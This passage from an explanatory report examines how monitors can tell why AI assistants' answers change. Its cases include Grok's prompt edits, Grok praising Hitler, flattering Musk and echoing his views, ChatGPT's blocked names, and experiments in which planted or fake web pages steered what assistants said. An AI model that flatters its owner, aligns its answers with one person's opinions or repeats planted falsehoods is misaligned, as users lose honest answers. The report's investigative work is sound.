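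The answer in the third row changed after Musk complained about it and promised to "fix that by morning". The timing suggests a link, but the Times's test is better evidence. If the model behind the API stayed the same, only the prompts or chance could have made the answers differ. xAI's version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

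The overall move to the right is less certain than the changes on particular questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, but about a third had moved left, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If every answer were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur about three times in ten. This calculation ignores how far each answer moved, which also matters. A single average is a poor summary of a prompt change's effects because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

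Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that early that July xAI had also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see whether the behaviour stops. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that three passages in the instructions were responsible. The passages told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human".

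Two of those three passages are about style, not politics. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post presumably does the most damage when the post is hateful, so a monitor that sent only polite questions might have recorded nothing unusual. Checking the published prompts would not have helped much either, because Willison found that the line about political correctness was missing from their history.

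xAI soon had to fix another problem. When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that, according to a company statement that Willison reproduces. When a user asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis, and Willison also found a new line telling it not to trust other people's web pages about itself. Until then, a post by Musk could have changed Grok's stated opinion overnight without anyone at xAI editing the model or the prompt. A monitor would have had trouble telling that from a new instruction.

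### The week Grok praised Musk

In November 2025, Grok began to rate Elon Musk above almost everyone. One user asked whether it would have picked Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk in the 1998 NFL draft. Manning became one of American football's great quarterbacks, but Grok chose Musk "without hesitation", according to AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025). Grok also called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

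The cause of Grok's sycophantic praise of Elon Musk is still uncertain, although xAI publishes Grok's prompts. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that xAI had updated them three days earlier. The additions banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs, which should have reduced the praise if it had any effect. xAI had also released a new model, Grok 4.1, that week. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to produce such answers.

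When The Verge's reporter asked the private Grok chatbot to compare Musk with James, the answer was that James had "a significantly better physique". This single answer suggests that the cause was specific to the version on X, which could have had a different model, an unpublished instruction or the surrounding posts as input. There was also a hint that the model itself was at fault. According to the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank, the published prompt described Grok as tending to cite its creators' public remarks and included the words "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

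A monitor could test Musk's explanation by asking the same leading questions many times each, with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's. If the wording alone were responsible, Grok's answers would also favor Jeff Bezos over Peyton Manning. The posts that people shared can't show this, because people share the most absurd answers they see. Some of Grok's posts also disappeared within hours, so nobody could count them afterwards.

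### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

The filter that blocked the name David Mayer is a much clearer case. Reddit users reported the block on 26 November 2024, and OpenAI had lifted it by 3 December. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that still caused errors: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Whenever a blocked name came up, in any context, ChatGPT wrote "I'm unable to produce a response" or a similar message and ended the conversation. The API and OpenAI's testing site for developers handled the names normally.

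Entrepreneur reported that after the fix, ChatGPT said "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked for more detail. OpenAI blamed a tool's mistake. It also said that it sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, in a statement that Mind Matters quotes from TechCrunch.

OpenAI did not explain the other names. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly about an invented harassment scandal. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* dismissed Ars Technica's explanation as speculation, and Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, objected in the comments. Edwards has good evidence that a fixed list of names existed and that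 it probably began with Hood, but the reason for each later name is a guess. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, and got no error, so suing OpenAI was not enough to put someone on the list.

A monitor that queried the website about Mayer every day could have detected the change with little data. If ten runs one day produced ordinary answers and ten the next produced errors, a permutation test would give a p-value of about 1 in 90,000. But the monitor would have to store the errors. A tool that repeats the last good value when a query fails, as Ranqo's does, would have shown no change throughout the episode. A tool that used the API would also have shown no change, but correctly, because the API's answers had not changed.

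Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the block on Mayer began, because 26 November is only the date somebody noticed it. A filter can also affect answers about a seemingly unrelated subject. If Arden, the invented shoe brand, had hired a finance chief named David Faber, answers to "Who runs Arden?" could have started to end in an error, and Arden's marketers might well have mistakenly blamed their new staff page.

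### New pages on the web

Some organizations publish something and then check whether the assistants repeat it. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began questioning ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before it published an article about a false claim, and again afterwards. In the first five months it listed 33 major errors in answers given before publication and six in answers given after.

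Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it repeated or how many times it asked each one, so the drop from 33 to six can't be read as a correction rate. Several models had said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real, and all of them gave the correct answer after the article appeared. When asked about fake images of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

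The corrections sometimes came within days, but timing alone can't show that Full Fact caused them. Other journalists write about the same rumours, and Full Fact did not track similar claims that it hadn't written about for comparison. It also requested ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a model, so an update could have come between the two questions. The best evidence that Full Fact caused the corrections is that several corrected answers drew on its articles.

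OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the API. Google added that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the articles were already online, so the test is weak evidence of what the website would have answered on the morning a rumour started.

Using an invented company avoids some of these problems, because no model can have learned about it in training and no other journalist is writing about it. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for Ahrefs, made up a seller of luxury paperweights called Xarumei, gave it a website and asked eight AI tools 56 questions about it. Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ and three false stories that contradicted each other. Almost every tool used some of the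 false information during the two-month test.

The tools differed widely even before the false stories appeared. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly, according to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*. Perplexity failed about 40% of them by confusing Xarumei with the electronics maker Xiaomi. Claude scored 100% for scepticism, but Search Engine Journal points out that it had not visited the website, which could equally count as a failure.

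The test shows that new pages can change answers where little else exists to contradict them, as is true of many small companies. Search Engine Journal therefore goes slightly too far when it also argues that the results don't apply to real brands, because Xarumei had no history and its own website carried no more weight than the false ones. But the test can't show how a false story would fare against thousands of older pages about Nike.

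One real company, Seer Interactive, reports that it changed the assistants' answers about turnover among its account managers, which it says reflected a misconception. This is weak evidence, because it is a before-and-after comparison from a single company that sells this kind of help. Martinez explains that such comparisons mislead unless the questions and conditions match, because the effect of a new page is otherwise mixed up with the ordinary variation in the answers.

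In one of the most tightly controlled experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), whose study Martinez reviews, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for a question, rewrote one of them, and compared the answers. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gives earlier passages more weight. Because the researchers supplied the page, the experiment measures how much an assistant uses a page it has already found. It doesn't test whether an assistant will find the page, though marketers often cite the result as a 40% gain in visibility. None of the 45 studies in Martinez's survey shows a technique that has a lasting effect, across several assistants, on whether a page is found.

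Using competitors as a control group has a further problem, which is that one company's changes can affect another's results. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to the page in fifth place, its share rose by 115%, while the same treatment reduced the share of the page in first place by 30%. The shares have to add up to 100%, so when one page's share rises, the combined share of the others falls. If Arden improves its website and then compares itself with Bexley, Arden's changes may have caused part of Bexley's fall, in which case the gap will overstate what Arden gained. Arden could make a better comparison among its own facts by correcting ten of its 20 outdated pages, chosen at random, and seeing whether the assistants' errors disappear faster for those ten.

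### Answers with and without search

A change to web pages can affect an answer quickly only if the assistant searches the web. Tannenbaum compared answers by the contents of their search records. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the brand.

| Search record | GPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the brand nor its website appears | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| The answer cites the brand's website | 49.0% | 58.4% |
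| It cites the website, and the assistant searched for the brand by name | 91.4% | 100% |

These figures don't show what causes a mention, and neither does Tannenbaum's comparison of answers to the same prompt. An assistant that searches for "Arden running shoes" came up with Arden before the search, perhaps from its training.

For part of the same study, Aiso asked a ChatGPT model 16 questions ten times each with web search available. Four of the questions produced no citations in any run, but answers without links could still name established companies. Tannenbaum doesn't conclude that those names came from training, because an assistant may retrieve a page without showing it.

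Separating the effects of training and search requires testing the assistant with search on and with search off. Chen and Koudas did this and found that search steadied the rankings of small software vendors. Running both tests on two dates can help explain a change. Suppose Arden's mention rate with search falls from 60% in March to 45% in April. If its rate without search stays at 30%, the model's recall of Arden has not changed, and the cause is probably the web pages or how the assistant finds and uses them. If the rate without search also falls, from 30% to 15%, the model or its instructions have probably changed.

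Detecting these falls takes about 170 independent answers per month with search and 120 without, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The monitor also has to control whether the assistant searches. In Tannenbaum's sample of real ChatGPT prompts, the assistant searched for 18 of 23 commercial questions and only 2 of 55 informational ones, so a small change of wording from "best running shoes" to "how running shoes differ" could be enough to turn search off.

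### Advertising

When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that the ads would be clearly labelled, separate from the answers, and would not influence them. A promise like this doesn't cover indirect effects. If an advertising campaign leads bloggers to review Arden's shoes, ChatGPT may find the reviews and recommend Arden more often, even though OpenAI has kept its promise.

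An advertiser could test the promise without help from OpenAI. Arden could toss a coin each week to decide whether to buy ads, keep everything else the same, and ask ChatGPT the same questions every week. The coin toss matters because companies normally advertise when they launch a shoe, which is also when the press writes about them. Effects that last beyond the week, such as new reviews, would still blur the comparison. To detect a rise of five points, the test would also need well over a thousand independent answers from weeks with ads and as many from weeks without.

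Peec AI's software keeps ads separate. If the monitor's software doesn't, Arden's mention rate will jump on the day the campaign starts, and the chart will look like proof that OpenAI broke its promise.

### What each cause looks like on a chart

The table gives the expected pattern for each cause. The last row covers changes the monitor makes to its own methods, such as using a new scorer.

| Cause | Onset | Subjects | Assistants | API or product |
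| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New instructions | sudden | one or many | one | product |
| New filter | sudden | one name or topic | one | often product only |
| New model | sudden, or gradual during a rollout | many | one provider's | both, perhaps on different dates |
| Changed web pages | days or longer | one | several that search | both, if the API searches |
| More or less searching | sudden | many, small companies most | one | either |
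| Advertising, if it affects answers | with the campaign | advertisers and rivals | those that carry ads | product |
| The monitor's software | sudden | many | often all | depends on what changed |

The speed of a change helps identify its cause only if the monitor takes readings often enough. Some answers in Full Fact's test improved within days, so on a weekly chart the effect of a new web page can look as abrupt as that of a new instruction. Averaging over a long period can instead make sudden changes look gradual, as a 28-day average would have done when xAI changed Grok's prompt on 6, 11 and 15 July 2025, with a temporary rollback in between. A quick return to normal is also ambiguous. Grok's answers recovered in February because xAI removed a line from the prompt, but the changes in Sonnet and Opus that Vasilyev recorded also ended within days, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why.

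The cause of a change is easier to narrow down when the change affects many subjects. A change that affects answers about shoes, laptops and senators on the same day, as happened when Mistral replaced its Think mode, can hardly come from a few new web pages. A narrow change rules out far fewer causes, since the February instruction, the filter on Mayer's name and Full Fact's articles each affected a small set of questions. The rise in abortion refusals that AI Watchman recorded was also narrow, and is as consistent with a filter as with further training.

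Comparing assistants does not reliably show why an answer changed. News should change several assistants' answers at once, but two Gemini models kept their errors about Artemis after Grok and another Gemini model had dropped theirs. Someone tracking only Grok and one of those two Gemini models might have concluded that xAI had changed something and Google had not. If every assistant's answer changes on exactly the same day, whoever runs the monitor should check its software before looking for news.

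Comparing the API with the product gave the clearest result in the Mayer case, where the name failed on the website but worked through the API. The comparison needs more care with Grok, which had at least two products. The Grok account on X praised Musk while the private chatbot did not, and a monitor that recorded both as "Grok" would have mixed their answers together.

Some causes remain hard to tell apart even with all four signs. An instruction to ignore certain sources looks like a change on the web, because the links disappear and the answers without search stay the same. The monitor can open the missing pages and check whether other assistants still cite them. If the pages are online and only Grok has stopped using them, a change on the web is probably not the cause, but an ordinary change to Grok's search ranking would look the same as an instruction. In February 2025, the text of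 the instruction and Babuschkin's confirmation were needed to establish the cause.

When a new instruction and a new model are introduced at the same time, it is hard to tell which one changed an answer. Rerunning the old prompt on the new model would separate their effects, as the Times's test did for different versions of Grok's prompt. But this requires the provider to publish the whole prompt, and in July 2025 the line that xAI blamed for Grok's answers was not in the public record.
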